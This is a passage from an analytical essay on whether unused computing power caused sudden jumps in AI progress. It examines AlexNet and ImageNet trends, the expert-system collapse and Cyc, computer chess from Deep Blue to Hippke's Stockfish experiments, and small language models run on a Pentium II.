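But raw error is a poor scale because going from 50 percent to 49 is much easier than going from 2 percent to 1. The discontinuity is 4.1 years if the error rate's logarithm follows a straight line and 5.7 years if its reciprocal does. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the three results as 3, 4 and 6 years and concludes that AlexNet was not a discontinuity of more than ten years.

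That conclusion is fragile because the old trend is a line through two points, so luck in either year's winning entry would skew it. The 2012 contest provides another estimate. No entry using the older methods beat the 2011 record that year, which suggests that those methods had taken two years to gain 2.4 points. That would halve the old rate and make the discontinuity larger.

| Scale | Trend from 2010 to 2011 | Older methods' gain spread over 2010 to 2012 |
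|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4.1 years | 10.2 years |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 5.7 years | 13.5 years |

Neither column is very reliable. The data rule out a jump of a century, but they don't distinguish a jump of three years from one of thirteen. They also don't show how fast image recognition improved before 2010, when researchers used smaller image collections and scored results differently.

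The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell to 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014, and a Microsoft network reached 4.5 percent in 2015. On average the error rate halved about every 19 months, whereas at the 2010 to 2011 rate halving would have taken nearly eight years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that programs needed over 14 years to classify images as well as an untrained person, and then three more to pass a trained one.

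Progress stayed fast for at least three years after AlexNet, though it should have slowed if AlexNet had simply used up a stock of hardware. Some of this progress came from more people working on the problem. In 2013, 24 teams entered the ImageNet competition, more than in the previous three years combined, and nearly all of them used convolutional networks.

### Dividing the credit

In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Hinton and his co-authors explained what had gone wrong in the 1980s, writing that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation." The speech overview by Deng, Hinton and colleagues adds that the networks also needed sensibly chosen starting weights and better software engineering.

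A comparison with LeCun's 1989 digit reader shows how much more computation. From the layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues give, AlexNet needs about 720 million multiplications to process one image. Counting the additions and the backward pass, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images, the training took about $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations. That is some seven million times as many as the digit reader needed. The factor breaks down as follows:

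| Quantity | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable values | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,100 |
| Images shown during training | 168,000 | 108 million | 640 |
| Multiplications per value per image | 6.6 | 12 | 1.8 |

The digit reader trained for three days and AlexNet for five or six, so nearly all of the increase in computation came from speed. AlexNet's two graphics cards did about four million times as many useful operations per second as the 1989 workstation. That figure is at the high end of what cheaper hardware can explain. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grew 100 to 1,000 times a decade, which compounds to between 40,000 and eight million times over 23 years. The 1989 program also used its machine inefficiently, performing about 250,000 arithmetic operations a second on a computer rated at ten million instructions a second.

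Labeled images were the second shortage. AlexNet had 165 times as many training examples as the digit reader, and each was a color photograph. Fei-Fei Li began collecting the photographs at Princeton in 2007, against the advice of a mentor who thought the idea went much too far. She and a student calculated that hired undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label them. Using Amazon's new crowdsourcing service, Mechanical Turk, cut this to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images. The full collection came out in 2009, three years before AlexNet.

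In the epilogue to the reprint, Hinton and his co-authors call this dataset "the essential missing ingredient." It depended on search engines, millions of people uploading photographs, and a large online workforce, none of which existed in 1990. The photographs, like the parliamentary records that IBM used for translation, accumulated regardless of the slump.

The paper also reports a few tests of what each part contributed. A network with half as many feature detectors in its convolutional layers, trained on one graphics card, had an error rate 1.2 points higher. Two of the smaller technical changes lowered the error rate by 1.2 and 0.3 points. A network with an extra layer, first trained on the full 15 million images, had an error rate of 16.6 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for one without the additional data.

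Each of these tests changes one thing slightly in a system that already works, so none comes close to explaining the gap of about ten points between AlexNet and the runner-up. Removing a whole ingredient would have done far more damage. A network with 60 million adjustable values would have memorized the tens of thousands of labeled images in most earlier collections. At the speed ratio the Lugano group measured, training on one ordinary processor instead of the graphics cards would have taken well over a year. The faster units were the easiest to do without. If their sixfold gain in learning speed carried over to AlexNet, training with the old S-shaped units would have taken about five weeks instead of five or six days. Dropout mattered more than the faster units because the network overfitted badly without it.

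Giving compute, data and technique each a percentage is therefore misleading, but the three changed by very different amounts after 1989. Compute grew by a factor of millions and the number of labeled examples by a factor of hundreds, while the best documented improvement in training saved a factor of six.

### Whether suitable hardware had existed unused

For an overhang to build up during the slump, researchers must have had access to hardware that could have trained large networks. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, doubts that they did. She uses "hardware lottery" to mean that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. In her account, deep networks lost this lottery for decades. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel, which makes them bad at multiplying large tables of numbers. But they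 kept getting faster, so a specialized chip would soon have been obsolete, and chipmakers had little reason to build one.

Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker argues that most of them suited logic programming rather than neural networks, and that the more promising neural chips were abandoned because they had no consumer market to pay for new versions. According to a Web of Stories interview about the computer company Thinking Machines, the company's parallel computer failed for a different reason: people tried neural networks on it, but it was "thousands of times too slow."

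The arithmetic supports the second explanation for the early years. A supercomputer of 1990, at a billion operations a second, would have taken about 15 years to train AlexNet, however well the program suited it. By 1998 the largest experimental supercomputers could have trained it in about two days if the program had used their full speed, but physicists were using them. On the 500 MIPS computers AI researchers had that year, training would have taken 30 years.

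Hooker overstates the difficulty when she writes that it wasn't possible to train networks with several layers on ordinary processors. LeCun's group trained a seven-layer network with 60,000 adjustable values in the 1990s, and any of the Lugano networks could have reached an error rate below 1 percent in a few days on a 2010 processor. Her best example shows how badly researchers used the hardware they had. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats, among other things. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

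Two stocks of idle hardware became available at different times. Large clusters of ordinary processors existed through the 2000s, but communication between the machines was too slow for the usual training method, so companies such as Google had to write new software before they could use them. Graphics cards became practical only with CUDA in 2007. In either case, the overhang that researchers could have used was a few years old in 2012, although the slump had lasted nearly two decades.

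### Stored hardware and new money

The compute used to train leading systems rose suddenly above its old trend, as we would expect if researchers were drawing on accumulated hardware. Extending the trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to pre-2010 learning systems gives about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations for a 2012 system. AlexNet used roughly a thousand times as many. That is ten doublings, or about 18 years of growth at the old rate, though the uncertainty in the old doubling time allows for anything from 10 to 32 years. There are also always individual systems well above or below such a line.

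The rise happened in more than one step. Training the best Lugano network of 2010 took over $10^{15}$ weight updates, which at six operations per update is about 30 times above the same trend line. Within a few years, neural network researchers went from using about as much compute as the trend implied to using a thousand times more.

They did this without a bigger budget. A GTX 580 cost around $500 new, so the two cards together cost about a tenth of the $10,000 that Moravec gives for a workstation of the late 1980s. Measured by what the old budget would buy at the new prices, this was a real hardware overhang, and researchers used a large part of it between 2009 and 2012. The thousandfold surplus of compute went with a moderate jump in performance. AlexNet was perhaps three to thirteen years ahead on the contest's main measure, and better data and methods produced some of that lead.

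The growth after 2012 had a different cause. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, a 300,000-fold increase in a little over five years. (Sevilla and colleagues, with more systems and several more years of data, later found a doubling time closer to six months.) Hardware price-performance improves about sixfold in five years if it doubles every two years, and less than fortyfold even at the upper end of the Lugano group's range. The remaining factor of at least 8,000 came from using many more chips at once, running them for longer and designing specialized chips, most of which costs money. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had set up, and other large technology companies followed with laboratories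 of their own.

Most of the growth from 2012 to 2018 therefore did not come from an overhang. Without the new spending, growth would have fallen back to the rate at which price-performance was improving once researchers had moved to graphics cards.

Network size, measured by the number of adjustable values, shows no break in trend in 2012 across 139 learning systems from 1952 to 2021. This is consistent with the surplus of compute, because much of the surplus went into showing AlexNet more images. The number of adjustable values grew a thousandfold in the 14 years from LeCun's 1998 network to AlexNet, doubling every 17 months, which is an ordinary rate. AlexNet had 1.2 million labeled photographs to learn from, so there was also little point in making it much bigger.

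A break does appear in language models, at some point between 2016 and 2018, although the data are noisy and cover only some systems. No winter came before it. Language models can learn from ordinary unlabelled text, so the supply of examples no longer limited their size. At about this time, the industrial laboratories also decided that language was the most promising area, and moved their largest experiments there from game-playing systems. The largest language models suddenly got much bigger, while total compute kept growing at its existing pace. The hardware that language research had not been using was already running other experiments, such as systems that played Go.

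## Expert systems and Lisp machines after 1987

Historians, including Thomas Haigh, agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Computers improved as much during this slump as they did while neural networks were out of fashion. Neural networks later came back and used the new hardware, but expert systems never did.

### Rules written by hand

An expert system imitates a specialist by applying rules that people have written down. It has a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine that works out what follows from them. Suppose a program that checks orders for computers has these two rules:

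- If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- If the boards in the cabinet need more power than its supply provides, add a second supply.

Suppose a customer orders a drive but forgets the controller. One rule adds the controller, which takes the cabinet over its power limit, so a second rule adds a power supply. The inference engine that applies these rules would also work with rules about blood infections, so companies could sell it separately as a "shell".

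A program called XCON did this kind of checking for Digital Equipment Corporation. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, XCON's first release had 480 rules, and Digital boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

Getting the rules was slow. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to ask about the mistakes. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that the medical program MYCIN took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, which works out to about ten working days per rule.

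### Computers built for one language

AI programmers mostly wrote in Lisp, a language that stores both data and programs as lists, which can grow while the program runs. This is useful when programmers can't predict how much information a program will have to represent. But the computer has to keep finding memory for new lists and clearing out old ones, and the PDP-10 was bad at both. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues explain in *Symbolics, Inc* that its lists could refer to only $2^{18}$ memory locations, about 262,000, and that it had no instruction to help clear out old lists.

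In the 1970s, researchers at MIT designed the Lisp machine, a computer built to run Lisp, and gave each programmer their own. A short test program that occupied 576 bits on the PDP-10 occupied 160 on the Lisp machine. Programmers could pause a running program, rewrite part of it and let it continue. Symbolics, the leading maker of Lisp machines, started in 1980 and sold its first model in 1981. Most of its founders came from MIT's AI laboratory.

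### A billion dollars and a shortage of rules

Government money and fear of Japan added to the boom. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year program to build parallel computers for logical inference. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the development of the first expert systems, campaigned for a massive American response. Britain set up its Alvey program, and DARPA began Strategic Computing, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA's yearly support for AI rose from $14 million to $44 million. Texas Instruments, the oil-services company Schlumberger and other large firms started AI groups, and one founder recalled that a new expert system company seemed to appear every week.

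Strategic Computing assumed that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. It was reasonable to expect that speed from hardware, since a 120- to 240-fold improvement takes ten to twelve years at one doubling every 18 months, and DARPA was also paying for parallel machines. But writing 30,000 rules at the pace at which MYCIN's rules were written would take about 1,260 person-years.

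DARPA hoped to cut this labor with a generic expert system, a shell that a programmer could load with the knowledge for a new task. It hired two young Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Teknowledge's product was late and fell short of its goals. At IntelliCorp, each researcher worked on one part of the problem, and the parts did not fit together. By 1987 the target had fallen to 10,000 rules. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's former chief scientist, wrote that the field still had no theory for making rule-based systems larger while keeping their behavior understandable.

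Custom-built systems for narrow tasks did better. One that helped the US Pacific Fleet track its ships' readiness did in ninety minutes what had taken the staff fifteen hours.

### The collapse

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some people were calling the "AI Winter". In this scenario, Strategic Computing would collapse, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every startup would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Much of this had happened by the early 1990s.

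The market for Lisp machines fell first, as a comparison of Symbolics' product sales with spending by DARPA's computing office shows.

| Millions of dollars | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics, product sales (fiscal years) | 101.6 | 82.1 | 55.6 | – | – |
| DARPA, all AI and robotics | – | 47 | – | under 31 | – |
| DARPA, expert systems | 3.6 | – | 5.2 | – | 3.0 |

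DARPA's spending on expert systems was still rising when Symbolics' sales began to fall, so the later cuts can't have started the collapse. But military demand had probably already weakened. The Los Angeles Times article *Symbolics to Lease Space in Chatsworth to Rockwell* attributes the company's troubles in 1988 to slower spending by defense firms and competition from the workstation makers Sun and Apollo.

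These general-purpose workstations removed the reason to buy a Lisp machine. In a comment that lemonodor (2007) reprints, the programmer Paul Graham recalled that Lisp ran as fast on a Sun as on a Symbolics. If a special chip runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary one, ordinary chips catch up after two doublings in speed, or about three years. To keep its lead, a small company has to redesign its chip as often as much larger companies do. Customers also wanted computers that could run their other software. *Symbolics Lisp Machines*, an insider's account, admits that the company was slow to see this: "We believed our own 'dogma' even as it became less true."

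Companies that sold expert system software declined even though faster workstations meant their customers no longer needed an expensive machine. A large part of the reason was the cost of upkeep. According to KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, XCON had grown to more than 6,200 rules by 1988, and about half were expected to change every year as Digital's products changed. In 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even if all of them had worked on XCON, each would have had to revise about one rule a week. At $100,000 a person, the figure Moravec used for a researcher, they cost about $6 million a year. Digital could justify that with savings of $40 million, but few companies had a problem that valuable.

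Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, also blames inexperienced managers, products that didn't work with clients' existing systems, and inflated expectations. Relational databases also came to market through startups with university roots, and they became standard business equipment, so a general reluctance to buy new software was not the cause.

Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987 and made the cuts shown in the table. He thought that AI's existing methods would not scale up, that money could not produce the missing ideas, and that computers were still too slow. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which no number of rowers can do. Congress had already tightened the budget in 1986 to reduce the deficit, so part of the pause was external. But Schwartz's reasons were technical, and private investors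 withdrew because the products had disappointed them, so the pause was mostly internal. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with research prototypes.

Conference attendance shows how long the slump lasted. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. These figures probably exaggerate the decline in research, because the meetings of the mid-1980s had begun to resemble trade shows. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. The recovery in attendance was not a revival of expert systems. By the early 2010s, about a dozen specialized conferences, on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks, had taken over from the two general ones.

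### Faster computers and no leap

Between 1987 and 2012, compute per dollar grew about six thousandfold if it doubled every two years, and a hundred thousandfold if it doubled every 18 months. Programmers kept writing rule-based software throughout. Companies renamed it "business logic", and network security came to depend on it. Yet even with continued use and ever faster machines, there was no sudden improvement in rule-based software comparable to the one in speech or image recognition.

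DARPA's Strategic Computing program allows a comparison because it funded faster hardware and several kinds of AI at once. Roland and Shiman conclude that computing power made a significant difference in speech recognition and language understanding, where the results met or exceeded the original targets. Expert systems and vision were the great disappointments, and vision benefited least from the extra power. The comparison is imperfect, since budget cuts kept some of the parallel machines from the groups that were supposed to use them. Still, computing power clearly improved vision in 2012, so the obstacle in the 1980s must have been the methods.

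Rule-based AI did get a serious second try in the Cyc project, which had forty years of steady work. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a consortium that American companies had formed to compete with Japan. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalls noticing that almost every branch of AI was held back by the same problem, a lack of common sense. His staff therefore wrote down facts that everyone knows and no encyclopedia mentions. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat 1995). Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of such knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading.

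By 1995, according to Lenat's overview *CYC*, a hundred person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten assertions. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the totals after forty years at 2,000 person-years, 30 million rules and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The project had by then used all the labor Lenat had estimated, and Cyc still could not educate itself. Communications of the ACM gives higher figures of more than $500 million and 400 researchers, which are hard to reconcile with a hundred person-years by 1995 and may describe the whole consortium.

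Output per person on Cyc hardly changed. It was about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 afterwards, or less if Cyc itself derived some of the later assertions. Over the same three decades, compute per dollar grew at least ten-thousandfold.

Faster computers helped Cyc search for conclusions, which Wolfram thinks Lenat at first saw as the main problem (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). But this search runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described, so even ten thousand times the compute allows only a few more steps of reasoning. New uses also needed new handwritten knowledge. When the company Lucid adapted Cyc to find patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic, the work included adding information to the knowledge base (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, MIT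 Technology Review, 2016).

### Which input runs short

A simple model shows why the extra compute did so little. Suppose a system's performance $P$ depends on its knowledge $K$ and its compute $C$, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit:

$$P = \min\left[f(K),\; g(C)\right]$$

When people write the knowledge by hand, $K$ grows with the hours they work. Once $f(K)$ is the smaller term, a thousandfold increase in $C$ changes nothing. A system that learns from examples gets its knowledge by computing, so more compute raises $g(C)$ and, if there are enough examples, $f(K)$ as well. In real systems the limit is less strict, because a program that searches a few more steps can sometimes manage with fewer rules. But Cyc's record suggests that even a lot of extra compute replaces very few rules, which supports Hanson's point about problems limited by knowledge.

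The overhang argument therefore needs a condition, which is that cheap computers cause a jump when work resumes only if the resumed method can turn compute into capability. Neural networks could gain a great deal from the unused hardware available in 1995, while expert systems could gain almost nothing from it. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the price of computers.

This condition applies to a training overhang but not to a run-time overhang. If Cyc's staff had written enough assertions for it to learn by reading, and Lenat was right about what would follow, they would have had a human-level program and enough cheap hardware to run thousands of copies. That is very close to the late, software-limited AI that Shulman and Sandberg worried about. Cyc's failure shows only that compute can't speed up the development of such a program.

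### Whether the winter helped other methods

Haigh argues that AI became more varied during the slump because researchers who lost faith in the dominant approach made room for new approaches. Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without planning in a detailed model of the world. Other researchers bred programs by repeatedly recombining the most successful ones. The most important change was a turn to probability. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks linked beliefs to observations and revised the probabilities as new data arrived, whereas expert systems had at best attached arbitrary confidence scores to their conclusions. If Haigh is right, the winter may have sped up algorithmic progress, and the overhang argument rests on a false assumption that software does not improve during a slump.

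DARPA's budget gives this some support. While Schwartz was cutting funding for expert systems, he raised spending on speech recognition and started programs in neural modeling and machine learning. Researchers may also have found it easier to publish work on probability once funders no longer favored rule-based systems.

The dates fit less well. Pearl was working on Bayesian networks by the mid-1980s, at the height of the boom. Backpropagation caught on in 1986, and IBM's statistical work on language began even earlier. At most, the winter helped these methods spread. It also made grants harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. The new openness had limits too, since neural networks, which would eventually make the best use of cheap compute, stayed marginal until the 2010s. South Korea could provide a useful comparison, because AI funding and publications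 there kept rising through the late 1980s and early 1990s. If Korean researchers turned to statistics just as quickly, the slump did not cause the change.

Where researchers changed methods early, they left less unused compute to cause a jump. Statistical methods had become mainstream in language processing by about 1992, and the people using them took advantage of cheaper processors and memory throughout the slump.

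## Computer chess, which kept its access to fast computers

Between 1960 and 1990, chess programmers had access to fast computers that most AI researchers lacked. *AI's Sudden Boil* notes that the game's prestige led computer companies to lend them their most powerful machines. Some researchers also built hardware that could only play chess. Chess therefore shows how a branch of AI develops when little unused computing power accumulates. If the overhang argument is right, computer chess should have progressed steadily.

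*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tracked chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that their compute use grew by 38 percent a year. This is close to 41 percent, the annual growth in price-performance if it doubles every two years. At 38 percent a year, compute grows about 16,000-fold in three decades, while Moravec's typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS.

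### What a faster computer buys in chess

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. It therefore runs into the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill thought would cancel any advantage from faster machines. In chess, however, searching even slightly deeper makes a program play much better.

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player who is $d$ points stronger than an opponent should score on average

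$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collects older estimates of what speed is worth on this scale. A computer six times as fast can search about one move deeper. When Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other in the 1970s, each extra move of depth added about 200 points, though the gain shrank once the program was searching more than seven moves ahead. Chess programs thus needed exponential growth in compute to improve at a constant rate, and for sixty years they got it.

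### The rating record

The best continuous record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which played programs against each other at tournament speed. Its top rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3502 in 2018, or about 55 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in that period equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and one equal to four years, in 2008. The earlier record is rougher but also shows steady improvement. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, puts computer chess at 800 points in 1956 and over 2700 in 1997, and Grace describes progress as smooth from the 1960s until about 2008. Chess progress did not visibly slow during the downturns of the 1970s and late 1980s.

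The SSDF ratings reflect hardware as well as software, because the association replaced its test computers every few years. Their processor speeds rose from 4 MHz at the start of the list to 3.6 GHz by 2018. One such change partly explains the jump in 2008, when the top rating went from 2935 to 3238 in a year. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved to a faster computer with four processor cores. Grace reports that the average program gained 120 points from the new hardware. Subtracting those points reduces the jump from about four years of progress to about two.

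The list shows what programmers achieved on fixed hardware between changes of computer. From 2001 to 2007 the leading programs all ran on the same 1.2 GHz processor, and the top rating still rose by 226 points, or 38 a year. From 2008 to 2016, on the next computer, it rose by only 16 a year, so software progress was less regular than the overall curve suggests.

### Deep Blue, eight years ahead

Deep Blue, the most famous chess computer, never appeared on the Swedish list. It grew out of two machines that students at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Part of that team moved to IBM, which paid for much larger successors. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the final version, which combined 30 ordinary processors with 480 chips designed only for chess. An earlier version lost to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4 to 2 in February 1996. The final version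 beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997.

In long searches during that match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second. A leading program for home computers examined 15,000 to 20,000, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, an article in *BYTE*. The best home program of 1997 was rated 2418 on the Swedish list and Kasparov about 2860, so Deep Blue was perhaps 440 points ahead. At the usual improvement of 55 points a year, that was a lead of eight years. Programs on ordinary personal computers reached Kasparov's level in about 2006.

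Deep Blue's lead was smaller than expected from its speed. Thompson and colleagues find that ten times the compute goes with 242 more Elo points. By that measure, a machine 7,000 times as fast should have been about 930 points better, twice the actual lead. The comparison is crude, because six games are too few to establish a rating precisely and the Swedish scale may not match the human one. But Campbell and colleagues give a plausible reason for a shortfall: earlier research had dealt with programs that searched orders of magnitude fewer positions, so nobody knew how best to use so much speed. The team left out null-move pruning, a shortcut for skipping unpromising lines, because it had not seen enough evidence that the method worked. It also built in a connection for extra search hardware but ran out of time to use it.

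The overhang argument assumes that developers can quickly make use of a large stock of hardware. The Deep Blue team had years to prepare, but still seems to have got only part of the benefit that a field that acquired the same hardware gradually would have had. Two years after the match, Hsu (1999) suggested in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that a single redesigned chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

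### How much of the progress came from hardware

Estimates of hardware's share differ widely. Grace puts it at about half but warns that the figures are very noisy. Thompson and colleagues say that variation in compute explains 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Software and hardware both improved steadily over the same sixty years, so comparing ratings with compute attributes gains from software to compute as well. Separating the two requires running old and new programs at the same speed.

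Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, compared old and new chess programs in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021). He first set Stockfish, the leading free chess program, against Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the gap was too large to measure. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good consumer processors had become only 8 times as fast.

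In doublings, software supplied five and hardware three, so hardware accounted for three eighths of the progress. Hippke puts hardware's share at 30 to 50 percent. He divides the 189 points that the older version gains from 8 times the compute by the gap between the two versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on who measures it. But that gap is only software's contribution at equal speed. Adding hardware's 189 points to the total lowers its share to 23 to 33 percent. These tests used fast games and cover eight unusually productive years for Stockfish, so they don't refute Grace's estimate that hardware supplied half of the progress over the longer period.

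### Measuring the overhang after the fact

In his main experiment, published in 2020, Hippke estimated how well a recent chess program would have played on older computers. By his estimate, Stockfish 8, from 2016, plays at about 3,400 Elo on current hardware, about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 desktop, and at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer. He put the hardware overhang in chess at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

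He repeated the work a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), which gives the method in full:

1. Find a starting point. Stockfish 8 has a rating of 3302 on a processor where it examines 777,000 positions a second and has an average of 22.5 seconds a move. That comes to 17.5 million positions a move.
2. Play the program against a copy of itself with half the time. The score over 100 or more games shows how many points the slower copy has lost.
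3. Halve the time again and repeat, down to about 4,300 positions a move.
4. Use measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors to find when personal computers could first search that many positions.

| Positions examined per move | Elo | Points lost per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 | – |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 41 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 98 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 182 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 268 |

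Slowing the computer weakens a modern chess program only a little at first, and then a great deal. The overhang is therefore smaller on earlier computers, because no program can do much on a slow enough machine.

In this second version, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on the hardware of 1997 rather than 1994, nine years before real programs for personal computers reached it. The new date is hard to reconcile with the figures in the same post. By interpolation, the program needs to search about 83,000 positions a move for a rating of 2850. Hippke lists a Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 positions a second and a 386 from 1989 at 1,000, so they would take about 13 and 83 seconds, well within the three minutes a move that Kasparov's match allowed. If the ratings are comparable and the program could fit on a 386, the gap might be as long as seventeen years. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor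 of a few" in matching speeds to years before 2000.

Some of the problems readers raised turn out to be small. More memory adds only a few points, and stored tables of solved endgames add about 50. One reader asked whether a rating of 2800 meant the same in the 1990s as it does now, and Hippke thought it did. The shape of the curve is less certain, since Houdini 3, another strong program, gave quite different results in a similar experiment. Games between copies of one program also exaggerate differences in strength. In the Stockfish team's own tests, the 2013 and 2021 versions were 631 points apart, but on a list that compares many programs they are 379 apart. Hippke's ladder consists entirely of such games, so it probably overstates what Stockfish loses on slow machines and understates the overhang.

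Computer chess had an overhang of ten years even though the field never stopped. This is because running a later program on an earlier computer reveals an overhang wherever software has improved in between. The overhang in chess never produced a jump, because programmers found the improvements a few at a time. A large overhang of this kind is dangerous only if someone finds most of the missing software at once.

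### Why neural engines do worse on old machines

Stockfish 8 scores a position with a formula that people wrote and tuned, which takes very little calculation. Leela Chess Zero runs each position through a large neural network trained by self-play, so a slow machine can evaluate very few positions. The network also has to fit in memory, and it runs best on graphics cards, which old computers lacked. In a discussion of his results, Hippke reported that Leela gains slightly more than traditional programs from extra compute and loses more when compute is scarce. If future AI systems are like Leela, old hardware will be less useful to them than the Stockfish experiment suggests, and the overhang will be smaller.

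That discussion took place under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for experiments of this kind. One reader gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that can play at a high amateur level on one processor core while trying only one continuation per move. Older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. KataGo's strength comes from its neural network, and the reader thought it implausible that anyone could have trained such a network on the processors of twenty years earlier.

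### Running a program and finding it

Christiano's question exposes the main limit of Hippke's experiment. He divides progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers better. He proposed two matches to separate them. In the first, the old program plays on its original hardware, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old program needs to catch up. If the new program needs a hundredth of the compute in the first match but the old program needs ten thousand times as much in the second, much of the apparent software progress was adaptation to faster machines.

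Christiano also wanted to exclude any knowledge developers had obtained with more compute than the old program's authors could have afforded. That would exclude much of the knowledge behind Stockfish, whose developers accept a change only after tens of thousands of test games against an earlier version. Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* reports that by June 2026 volunteers' computers had spent more than 20,200 years of processor time on over 10 billion such games.

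That is about a minute of processor time per game. Thirty thousand games, enough to judge one change, take about three weeks on a single modern core. By Hippke's figures, that core is about 700 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, so the same test would have taken the Pentium some forty years. Programmers in 1995 could have tested with shorter searches, but they would have been tuning a program for weaker play. Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, so it benefited from only the early part of this testing. Even so, Stockfish gained 120 points in the first year of the testing system, more than twice the usual rate for chess.

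A personal computer from the mid-1990s could therefore run a program as strong as Kasparov, but nobody could have developed that program on one. If Hippke's dates are right, his ten years are the most by which better programming alone could have hastened a desktop computer's win over Kasparov. Karpathy's improvements to the 1989 digit reader have the same weakness as evidence, since he already knew which methods work. The test games also don't fully separate hardware progress from software progress, because some of the improvement in software came from using more compute during development.

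This objection doesn't apply to a run-time overhang, because the copies only have to run on ordinary machines. Stockfish shows that this is possible, at least in chess. It was tuned with thousands of processor-years of computation, but it can play world-class chess on an obsolete computer.

### Language models on a Pentium II

Small language models give a more recent example. TechSpot reported that in December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran several of them on a Pentium II computer with Windows 98. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* gives the speeds in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with 260,000 adjustable values produced 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million produced about one. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion, produced 0.0093 tokens a second, or nearly two minutes per token, so a hundred-word paragraph would take about four hours.

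On the forum Hacker News, rahen argued that a Cray supercomputer or even a good workstation of the 1990s could have trained the smallest such model. He thought researchers lacked the right idea and the right datasets because rule-based AI dominated the field. Another commenter replied by quoting LeCun's group on the seven-layer digit reader it built in the 1990s. The group said it had not even considered a network that complex in 1989, because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than were available.

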